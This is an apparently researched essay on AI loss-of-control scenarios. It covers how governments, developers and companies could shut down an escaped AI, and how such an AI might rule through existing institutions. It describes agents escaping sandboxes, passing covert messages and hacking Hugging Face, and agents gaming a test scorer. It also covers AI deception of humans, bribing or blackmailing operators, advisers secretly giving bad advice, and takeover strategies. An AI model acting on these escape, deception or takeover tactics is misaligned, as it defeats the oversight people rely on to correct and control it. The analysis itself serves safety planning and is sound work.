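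Orders delivered in person are slower but may still spread quickly. If each person who receives an order briefs ten others, and each round of briefings takes three hours including travel, five rounds reach 100,000 people in 15 hours. That might be quick enough within one region, but it would use up most of the single day that separated success from failure in the earlier example of an AI that doubled its sites every day. A messenger whom the AI had deceived or bribed could also pass a false order to everyone further down the chain.

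Standing orders would avoid the delay. A government could tell operators to disconnect a data centre if they saw certain signs and could not reach anyone in authority. The AI could then no longer protect itself by cutting the telephone lines. But it could cause shutdowns by cutting the lines and faking the signs, and operators would sometimes shut down a healthy site by mistake. Standing orders therefore make the most sense for sites where a few hours without power would do little harm.

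### Would people carry it out?

Even a genuine order has no effect unless people obey it. An uncontrolled AI might bribe or blackmail the people who operate a critical switch, threaten their families, or persuade them that the government had been deceived. There is no direct evidence on how well this would work against soldiers, police officers or engineers in a real emergency. The AI would have some advantages, since it would only need to influence the few people whose refusal would matter, and it could study their messages to prepare a different argument for each of them.

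Police officers and military commanders do not decide alone. An officer who receives a strange message can show it to the officer in the next seat. A bribed commander has to give orders that seem normal to subordinates, some of whom may refuse or ask a superior. To turn a whole unit, the AI would have to deceive many people who know one another and can compare what they have heard. Slowing the unit down by spreading doubt would be easier, and may be all the AI needs to do.

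How easily an AI could block a shutdown also depends on how many people have to agree to the shutdown. Suppose five engineers are on duty at a data centre, and the AI has an independent 20% chance of winning over each of them.

| Rule for acting | Chance that the AI can prevent the action | Chance that the AI can cause the action |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may act alone | 0.03% | 67% |
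| All five must agree | 67% | 0.03% |

It is safer to let any one engineer carry out a shutdown, because the main danger is that the AI prevents it. A missile launch should require everyone's agreement, since the main danger is that the AI causes it. The real difference would be smaller than in the table, because an argument that convinced one engineer might also convince the others. Letting anyone shut down a data centre would also make accidents and ordinary sabotage more likely.

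People might disobey without any prompting from the AI. Hospital engineers might refuse to cut the power to their own patients, and staff who had heard nothing from their families for two days might go home. Many of the people the government needed would work for companies and would not be used to taking orders from officials. The RAND participants expected that shutting down robots and other connected machines would require help from the companies that make and deploy them. Some of those companies might be foreign, because the United States may import many of its robots.

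After a shutdown, someone has to confirm that it worked. A control-room screen is poor evidence if the AI may be able to change what it shows. A technician who walks through the building and finds the machines silent provides much better evidence, as does a simple electricity meter that is not connected to a network. With these checks, people can confirm fairly well that a particular site has shut down, but they cannot rule out a dormant copy elsewhere, so a government would eventually have to lift its emergency measures without being certain.

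### Armed forces with fewer people

This chain gets much of its strength from people who can meet, recognise one another and refuse orders. Armed forces that replace them with machines lose some of that strength. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, as saying that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Liao warns that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

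US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) points out that China's account of the meeting says AI should remain under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

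An officer who approves an attack based on AI-generated intelligence is formally in charge, but an uncontrolled AI that can alter that intelligence may be able to get the officer's approval. The officer is a real safeguard only if they can check the facts independently, for example by calling a soldier who can see the target, and have enough time to do so.

Human approval also does not ensure that the machines carry out their orders. Suppose an army has 1,000 armoured vehicles. If each has a human crew, and an AI has a separate 5% chance of turning each crew against the army, the army should expect to lose about 50 vehicles and is almost certain to keep more than 900. If all 1,000 run on the same software, and the AI has a 5% chance of breaking into it, the army will lose either all of them or none. The average loss is 50 vehicles in both cases, but only the automated army has a serious chance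 of losing its whole force at once, or of the AI taking command of it.

Automation has some advantages for the chain of command. Machines do not take bribes or desert, and a drone that works properly will carry out a lawful order that a frightened soldier might refuse. An army could also use several unrelated software systems, so that one intrusion would not disable everything, and keep some units that can fight with paper maps, couriers and vehicles that need no network. Such units would be valuable if an AI escaped control, but the competitive pressure that Aguirre describes would give generals a reason to get rid of them.

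## What would AI developers and other companies still control?

Many of the people a government would need during a loss of control work for companies. The AI developer knows how the system behaves, a cloud company usually owns the machines, and other companies operate the power lines and cables. How much power the developer would keep depends mainly on where the model's weights are. The developer can do more than any government to stop the system while every copy is on machines it controls, but it loses much of that advantage once a copy is on machines outside its control.

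### Before an escape

A developer that suspects something is wrong with its model can stop serving it, which ends every running copy. It can cut the model off from the internet, cancel passwords the model has obtained, and lock the weights away so nobody can restart it. It can also read logs of the model's actions and run monitoring software that raises an alarm while the model is still working. Outsiders can do these things only if the developer lets them.

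OpenAI used most of these powers in July 2026, after it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July its staff stopped the cybersecurity test that the agents were taking. They disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. They then found one more saved version still handling a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July, so it took OpenAI nine days to stop every version it knew of, even on its own systems.

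Switching off a model also leaves behind whatever it has made or stolen. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in a storage area, and used them to regain administrator access to a server. A developer therefore has to clean its systems as well as stop the model, and can't be sure it has found everything.

### What copying the weights changes

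A developer that holds the only copy of the weights can keep everyone else from using the model. It loses that power once a copy is on outside machines, and deleting the original does not restore it. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the affected weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. These steps make future theft harder but would not disable a working copy someone already had.

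Even under a lawful arrangement, a developer may be able to do little about a model running elsewhere. The US military uses Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has no back door into these systems and cannot directly see how the military uses them. It limits their use only by contract. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene. If Claude Gov began to behave dangerously, Anthropic would have to persuade its customer to act.

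With Claude Gov, the developer could at least contact the customer. If an AI had copied itself to hijacked machines, the developer would first have to find their owners, who might not know that anything was wrong. The developer would still own the weights and could ask a court to order their removal, but this formal authority would work only if the company hosting the copy obeyed the court.

Suppose a developer runs 200,000 copies of a model, and another 500 have escaped. If it stops serving the model, the 500 keep running, while the developer loses its revenue and perhaps its best tool for finding them. Whether it should shut down its own copies depends on why the 500 disobeyed. If the cause is in the weights, all 200,000 have the same fault, but the developer's copies may be safe to use elsewhere if the escaped copies' circumstances were the cause. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack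 on both: a model trained to be persistent, impossible test tasks, and messages from other agents that drew the model away from its goal.

### What the developer would still have

The developer would still have its own copy of the escaped model. It could run this copy on an isolated computer to test how it reacts to a threat or an offer, where it tries to hide, and which weaknesses it looks for. The results would be most useful in the first days, because an escaped model that had retrained itself would gradually become a different system. Even then, the developer's copy might recognise the test and behave differently.

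The developer's staff would also be hard to replace, since a government could not quickly train other people to know the model as well as they do. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to give outside experts broad access to investigate serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would include running the models involved and analysing their training data, which outsiders cannot do unless the developer agrees.

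Developers would have spare computing power too, but most of it is rented, so they would keep it only as long as the cloud companies honoured their contracts.

A developer would also decide who could use its other models for defence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on their own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

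In a larger crisis, developers could lift such restrictions for the defenders they trusted, and so influence which banks, hospitals and ministries got the best help. Downloadable models would limit this power, as they did in July, but less so if only the newest closed models could keep up with the uncontrolled AI.

### Who operates the switches

Cloud companies are best placed to stop an AI on their machines, because they can shut down one customer's computers while leaving the rest running. They also know who pays for which machines, which would help find a hidden copy of the AI. Power and telecommunications companies can act just as quickly but less precisely, since cutting a line may also disconnect a hospital. Chip companies generally can't switch off chips they have already sold, but they could stop supplying new ones, which would matter if the contest lasted for months.

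These companies would probably act without being ordered to if the AI attacked them. Hugging Face closed the security holes, removed the intruder and rebuilt its machines on its own initiative, and its interests were the same as the public's. But an uncontrolled AI might instead rent servers under a false name and pay on time, in which case the cloud company would lose money by investigating it closely.

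Even an honest company may wait too long, because it bears only part of the damage. Suppose a cloud company thinks there is a 1% chance that an uncontrolled AI is running at one of its sites. Shutting the site down would cost the company $200 million and would certainly stop the AI. If the AI is there and keeps running, it will cause $50 billion of damage, $5 billion of it to the company. A shutdown would therefore prevent $500 million of expected damage, but only $50 million of that would fall on the company, which is less than the shutdown would cost it.

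| | Cost of a shutdown | Expected damage from waiting | Chance at which a shutdown pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $200 million | $50 million | 4% |
| Everyone together | $200 million | $500 million | 0.4% |

The company would keep the site running, although shutting it down would be better for society as a whole. A government could change the company's decision by ordering the shutdown, or by paying more than $150 million of the cost. The company might welcome an order, which would help protect it from lawsuits by customers who lost service.

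Governments can put pressure on companies that refuse. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) list several ways to do this, including cutting AI companies off from state-backed electricity grids or cloud services, restricting their access to chips, and requiring them to use government-controlled data centres. They cite a forecast that data centres' electricity demand will more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year, so control of the grid could give governments more power over these companies. But where private companies run the grid, the government would need their cooperation to cut off an AI company's electricity.

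### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence about what companies would do comes from a series of incidents in 2026, of which the attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. The events that led to it began on 8 May, when an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get to the internet through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. Within days, other agents were using Artifactory as a message board to leave each other notes. By 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet, and around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board.

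A month later, agents took over Artifactory completely. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents continued until their traffic made the server unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. The incident managers did not yet understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

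Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and passwords they had found online to run their own code on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, removed the agents and informed the police. When it published its account on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

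OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate other activity by its agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack Hugging Face had been investigating (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

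If the victim had been a power company, officials would have spent those days like the participants in the RAND exercise, knowing that AI agents were attacking but not whose they were. They would have depended on OpenAI to find out and tell them. The agents had also stored stolen material in an account at another company and relayed traffic through an application hosted by a third, so the evidence was scattered across several firms.

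Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. One incident, on 18 June, involved a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. The government learned of it 84 days later.

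| What happened | Who noticed first | When the victim or government knew | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a server inside OpenAI, 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI, on 27 June | OpenAI itself was the victim | OpenAI, on 5 July |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July; it learned the source on 20 July | Hugging Face on its own systems, then OpenAI at the source |
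| Incident at a Medicare portal, 18 June | Unconfirmed | 10 September | Unconfirmed |
| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests dating back to April | Unconfirmed | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | Anthropic later halted external cyber tests |

In the cases where it is clear how the incident ended, the developers could still stop their systems. OpenAI did so within days of understanding what had happened, but it took 23 days after the alarm of 27 June to reach that understanding. There is no sign that a government agency was the first to notice any of the four incidents. In the Medicare case, the government did not know about the incident for almost twelve weeks.

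The incidents are much weaker evidence about an AI that had escaped for good. OpenAI's models were running on its own computers while they attacked Hugging Face, so they stopped when OpenAI switched them off. They also had a narrow aim. In a summary of an outside investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. An AI trying to stay free would have had more reason to copy its weights elsewhere and hide where it came from. The table also includes only incidents that somebody discovered and made public, so it may overstate how good companies are at detection.

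Outside investigators depended on the developer too. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI for the investigation reported in full in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the message board's origin in May and the decision in June to let the test continue, which are public only because OpenAI described them.

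There have been other incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 in which leading AI companies' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or made up results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents.

### The pauses that followed

Both companies then stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

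On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the probing of government websites. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

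These pauses show that a developer can stop valuable work even while competing with rivals. But the companies chose what to pause and for how long, and each could expect to restart. A pause that lasted until somebody had solved the control problem would be far more expensive, and no company has tried one. If a copy had already escaped, a pause would also do little except prevent the developer from training a more capable system that might escape too.

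### How states and companies strengthen and weaken each other

Singh and Reuel object to treating states and AI companies simply as rivals. They sort the relationship into four kinds of action, according to who acts and whether the other side gains or loses power, and give an example of each:

- **A company weakens a state.** Russia used Facebook, which belongs to Meta, to interfere in the 2016 US election. Meta's platforms also helped Russians get around their own government's control of the news.
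- **A state weakens a company.** The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a large platform's annual turnover.
- **A company strengthens a state.** Chinese government services and surveillance systems use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also follows the state's censorship rules.
- **A state strengthens a company.** The Trump administration loosened AI rules and backed Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

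Some of these actions would still matter after an escape. A fine is of little use against a company whose model has already escaped, but a state that had given a developer cheap electricity or protection from spies could have asked for information in return. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests this exchange for systems that developers use only internally, about which outsiders know very little. Such a system could gain resources inside the company without anyone noticing, or give the company great and unchecked power. If the government already had details of the system's abilities and safety measures, it would not have to start gathering them after something went wrong.

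Singh and Reuel note that a state which cooperates with a company and uses its technology to govern may come to depend on that technology. The state then looks stronger until it has to switch the technology off. Their study doesn't measure how much power either side gains or loses, and it leaves out how each side responds to the other's moves. It also covers mainly the United States, China and the European Union between 2023 and 2025, so it is more useful as a list of possible moves than as a forecast of who would prevail.

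States can also act directly against the people who run a company. According to Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026), the Chinese authorities barred two founders of Manus, an AI company, from leaving China while they reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta. A government could use the same power to keep a developer's experts available in an emergency, though making unwilling engineers solve a problem is harder than keeping them in the country.

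### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent test of a government's power over an AI developer is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

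On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he might declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, which would cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Together the threats implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

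In August the California court ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The appeals court's ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

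In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

The two rulings also concern different stages of the developer's control. The California court stressed that Anthropic can't access a model it has already delivered. The appeals court was concerned that the company might build Claude beforehand to refuse things the department wanted. Both can be true, since a developer shapes how a model tends to behave even if it can't give orders to a copy someone else is running.

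Neither side could force the other to accept its terms. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost a customer. Other suppliers were available, and Control Plane notes that OpenAI signed a deal with the department within days. Claude was not easy to replace, though. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in the bombing campaign in Iran a month after the ban. By August the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

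In a loss of control, the government would have less use for other suppliers. OpenAI can sell the military a substitute for Claude, but it can't explain the behavior of an escaped copy of Claude. The government could threaten Anthropic or compel it to hand over documents and weights, but it would still need willing engineers to interpret them. They would probably help, because a developer whose model was attacking the country would have strong reason to stop it. The courts, which took six months to reach a full ruling in California, would be too slow to settle any disagreement.

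The danger may come earlier, when a developer has noticed something odd and has to decide whether to tell anyone. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a warning from seventeen former officials that the appeals court's ruling would let administrations punish any company that fell out of favour, and could discourage developers from building in safeguards. A developer that feared such punishment might also keep quiet about a suspicious incident until it was certain, and so miss the days when its help would be most useful. Aviation authorities address a similar problem by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report their own mistakes.

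## Could an uncontrolled AI rule through existing governments and companies?

An uncontrolled AI that could get governments and companies to work for it might not have to defeat them. Offices, courts and firms would keep operating, and most people would notice little difference at first, but these institutions would decide in the AI's favor on matters that affected its goals.

### Why an AI might keep them

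The most practical reason for an AI to rule through existing companies is labour. Without enough robots, it would need human technicians and guards, whom companies already train, pay and supervise. An AI that controlled the companies' management could keep these arrangements, which it would have to recreate if it destroyed the companies.

The AI would also need someone to sign legal documents on its behalf. Under present law an AI is property (Salib and Goldstein (2026), *AI Rights for Human Safety*), and it cannot own anything or make an enforceable contract. A bank or a power company will deal with a registered firm but not with a runaway program, so the AI would probably work through a firm with human directors. The directors would have some leverage, because no court would make them hand over money they had promised to the AI.

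People mostly do as state officials ask, and this compliance is harder to build than a factory. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that even tax collection and public order rely on widespread voluntary compliance. An AI that ruled openly would lose much of this compliance and have to replace it with force. If it controlled only the source of the orders, it would benefit from the discipline Weber described, in which officials carry out even orders they think mistaken.

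Salib and Goldstein think that an AI might want human workers long after it could do every job better itself. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage. An AI that was short of chips would face a similar choice. If it wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible, every chip-hour it spent steering a maintenance robot would be one it couldn't spend finding primes, so it might prefer to hire a technician.

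This argument depends on which resource is scarce. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. An AI short of electricity would want the power that households use, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might take that power and let people starve. So an energy ministry might be useful to an AI that lacked chips but an obstacle to one that lacked electricity.

Ruling through people would also force the AI to work at their speed, and any of them could betray it. If 200 officials knew whom they were really working for, and each had a 1% chance of talking in a given month, the chance that at least one would talk in the first month would be 87%. With five such officials, it would be 5%. An AI would therefore have good reason to hide its role from most of the people working for it, and some ways of gaining control are much better suited to that than others.

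### How it could gain control

An AI that bribed or blackmailed officials would create witnesses. A bribed official knows that somebody is paying, though they may think it is a company or a foreign state. A blackmailed official has a strong motive to see the blackmailer caught, and the threat stops working once the secret is public.

Money can also buy influence legally. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. An AI behind a profitable company could hire lobbyists, fund research institutes and offer retiring ministers well-paid jobs. None of these people would have to know about the AI, and few of them would have done anything illegal.

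An AI system could persuade people without blackmailing or paying them, and even earlier, less capable systems were able to deceive people. Salib and Goldstein describe CICERO, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. It outplayed the average person partly by forming alliances and then breaking them. They also describe a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model had to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, and when the worker asked why it needed help, it pretended to be blind.

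Both examples involve strangers with little at stake. Diplomacy players expect betrayal, and a freelance worker has no reason to check a customer's eyesight. A defence minister has colleagues and security staff, and often has days to think. The examples are good evidence that an AI can invent a lie that suits the listener, but poor evidence that it could talk a government into serving it. Newer systems are presumably better at inventing such lies.

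An AI could control a government by winning over only part of it. In a parliament of 100 members where the governing party has 51 seats, always votes together and settles its position by majority, 26 members can decide what becomes law. The AI could look for people who already wanted something, such as a party about to lose an election or a general passed over for promotion, and offer them help without saying where it came from. Unlike people who stage a coup with an obedient AI, the people it helped would only believe that they were in charge.

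The safest way for the AI to rule might be to become an adviser whom nobody overrules. Suppose a minister makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 90% of the time, while the AI is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 11% of decisions, and the AI will be right in 11 out of 12 of those disagreements, so a conscientious minister will learn to defer to it. If the AI then deliberately gives bad advice on one decision in 100, its record will look the same as that of an honest adviser who sometimes makes mistakes.

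An uncontrolled AI could rule through an existing government without any official betraying the public or joining a conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. A minister who asks the same system all three questions has no independent way to check the answers. A second AI from another developer would help if the two systems did not share the same faults or work together.

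### What the conquistadors' allies gained and lost

An AI that relied on human allies would start with very little force of its own. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, argues that this need not stop it. He was objecting to the view that nobody can take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined, and he offered three cases from the early sixteenth century:

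- **Hernán Cortés** attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Spaniards therefore made up at most 1.2% of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors.
- **Francisco Pizarro** arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. The Incas played along because they thought this would keep him safe, but the Spaniards killed him the following year.
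- **Afonso de Albuquerque** captured important trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, against enemies whose technology was much like his own.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology, combined with better strategy and diplomacy learned from earlier conquests. On this view, an AI takeover might look like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers would win, and by then the advisers would be the real rulers.

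The people of Tlaxcala had been considering a rebellion against the Aztecs before Cortés came, and with his help they defeated them. They kept some privileges under Spanish rule, but the Spanish later broke the treaties they had signed with their allies and took control of the whole region. Once the Aztecs had fallen, Cortés no longer needed the Tlaxcalans to avoid defeat, and they had no other power to side with. A political faction that helped an AI defeat every other faction would be in the same position, because the AI would no longer need its help and no rival would be left for it to join.

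The main historical objection is that the Spanish conquests succeeded mostly because of disease. Smallpox and other European diseases killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, including soldiers and commanders, and Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan to find the Aztec chain of command in ruins. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and that an empire that lost 90% of its people would be only about ten times weaker, while the Spaniards had been outnumbered by far more than ten to one. Critics answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people can no longer organise itself, so it loses much more than 90% of its strength. They also pointed out that Afonso took ports rather than whole civilisations, and that Portuguese ships had large advantages at sea.

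Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, once limited his conclusion to times of chaos but withdrew the caveat after reading more history. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said that his overall opinion had not changed. The caveat still seems worth keeping, because three successful conquests can't show how often small forces fail, and a divided or disorganised society is easier to take over. The caveat may not limit the comparison much, though, since an AI that disabled telephones and payments could cause chaos itself. A more important difference is that the conquistadors could live off the land, while an AI depends from the start on electricity supplied by the people it intends to rule.

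Bengal is a closer precedent for rule through existing offices. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, a British trading firm, persuaded Mir Jafar to change sides during the Battle of Plassey. Mir Jafar commanded the army of the nawab, Bengal's ruler. He became nawab himself, but the Company removed him three years later. In 1765 the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in the name of the Mughal emperor. The money went to the Company, but the offices of nawab and emperor remained, and Indian officials went on collecting the taxes for some years.

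### What people could keep by bargaining

Mir Jafar got a throne because the East India Company found it easier to make a deal with him than to conquer Bengal alone. An AI might leave people something for the same reason. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out the standard model of why states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

Suppose everything at stake, such as land, energy and computing power, adds up to 1. The AI would win a conflict with probability *p*, but fighting would reduce its share by *c*. It can therefore expect *p* − *c* from a conflict and will refuse any deal that gives it less, so people can keep at most 1 − (*p* − *c*).

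| Situation | *p* | *c* | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, costly war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| AI much stronger | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| AI almost certain to win cheaply | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first row matches an example from Salib and Goldstein, in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. In the second row, people would win a war only 10% of the time but can keep 15% of the resources, because the AI will give up a little to avoid the destruction of a war.

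People can therefore improve their position without becoming more likely to win. If *p* stays at 0.99 but they can raise the AI's costs from 0.01 to 0.2, the most they can keep rises from 2% to 21%. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI badly but leave people able to use ordinary computers. The threat to cut power to data centres works the same way.

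Existing governments could still run schools, hospitals and courts with a small share of the economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 2% of it would be twice as much as the whole economy today. But governments would have no say over the other 98%, and they would keep their 2% only because it wasn't worth the AI's effort to take it.

The model assumes that both sides know *p* and *c*. If people believe the contest is even, they will expect 40% from a war and insist on at least that much. If the AI correctly puts its chances at 90% and its costs at 5%, it will offer no more than 15%, and the two sides will fight a war that neither would choose if they agreed about the odds. An AI that had hidden its strength to escape might have trouble convincing anyone afterwards that it was strong.

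The harder problem is that *p* may rise. Suppose the stake yields one unit of value a year for ten years. The two sides are evenly matched this year, as in the table's first row, but from next year the AI will be as strong as in the last row. If people fight now, they have an even chance of keeping 80% of the stake, which is worth 4 units over the ten years. If they make a deal, the AI will renegotiate as soon as it is strong enough, so they can get 0.6 this year and 0.02 in each of the next nine, or 0.78 in total. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would get only 1.18, so fighting is the better choice for them.

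This is called a commitment problem. The AI might sincerely want to avoid a war, but it can't credibly promise what it will do once it is stronger. Salib and Goldstein, citing Fearon, describe the same danger as a Thucydides Trap, in which a power that expects to decline attacks a rising one early. The AI could make its promise more credible by accepting something that kept *p* low, such as human control of chip factories and power stations. It would also have a motive to hide how fast it was improving, and a deal made in a fast takeoff might be out of date within weeks.

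### Would legal rights make a deal last?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their proposal is for AI of roughly human ability, within a wide margin, that could hurt people badly but could not be sure of winning a conflict with them.

In one model of the conflict, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Both sides therefore attack, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty doesn't help, because after a successful attack the victim would have no court left to enforce it.

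Small trades are different, because a court can enforce them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for a week's use of some computers, and either party could sue if the other cheated. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack, so a side that looks far enough ahead will prefer to keep trading.

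They argue that a right not to be deleted would work less well because it only takes something from people and gives it to the AI. The AI would expect people to withdraw the right as soon as it became inconvenient. Trade would give people their own reasons to keep the arrangement going.

Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade can reduce conflict between groups. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither group could quickly learn to do without the other, whereas an AI might quickly learn to do without people.

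Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic also leaves out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If the chance that trade breaks down after any one round is above 0.06%, the expected total never reaches 5,000, however long both sides intend to continue. With one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance of breakdown per year. During a fast takeoff, both sides might easily think the risk was higher.

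Even in the best version of Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AIs face a trust dilemma like the one between racing states, so each side will strike first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing what people intend, and they want to grant the rights before any AI is dangerous. If a government offered the rights only after an AI had escaped, the AI might reasonably suspect a trick.

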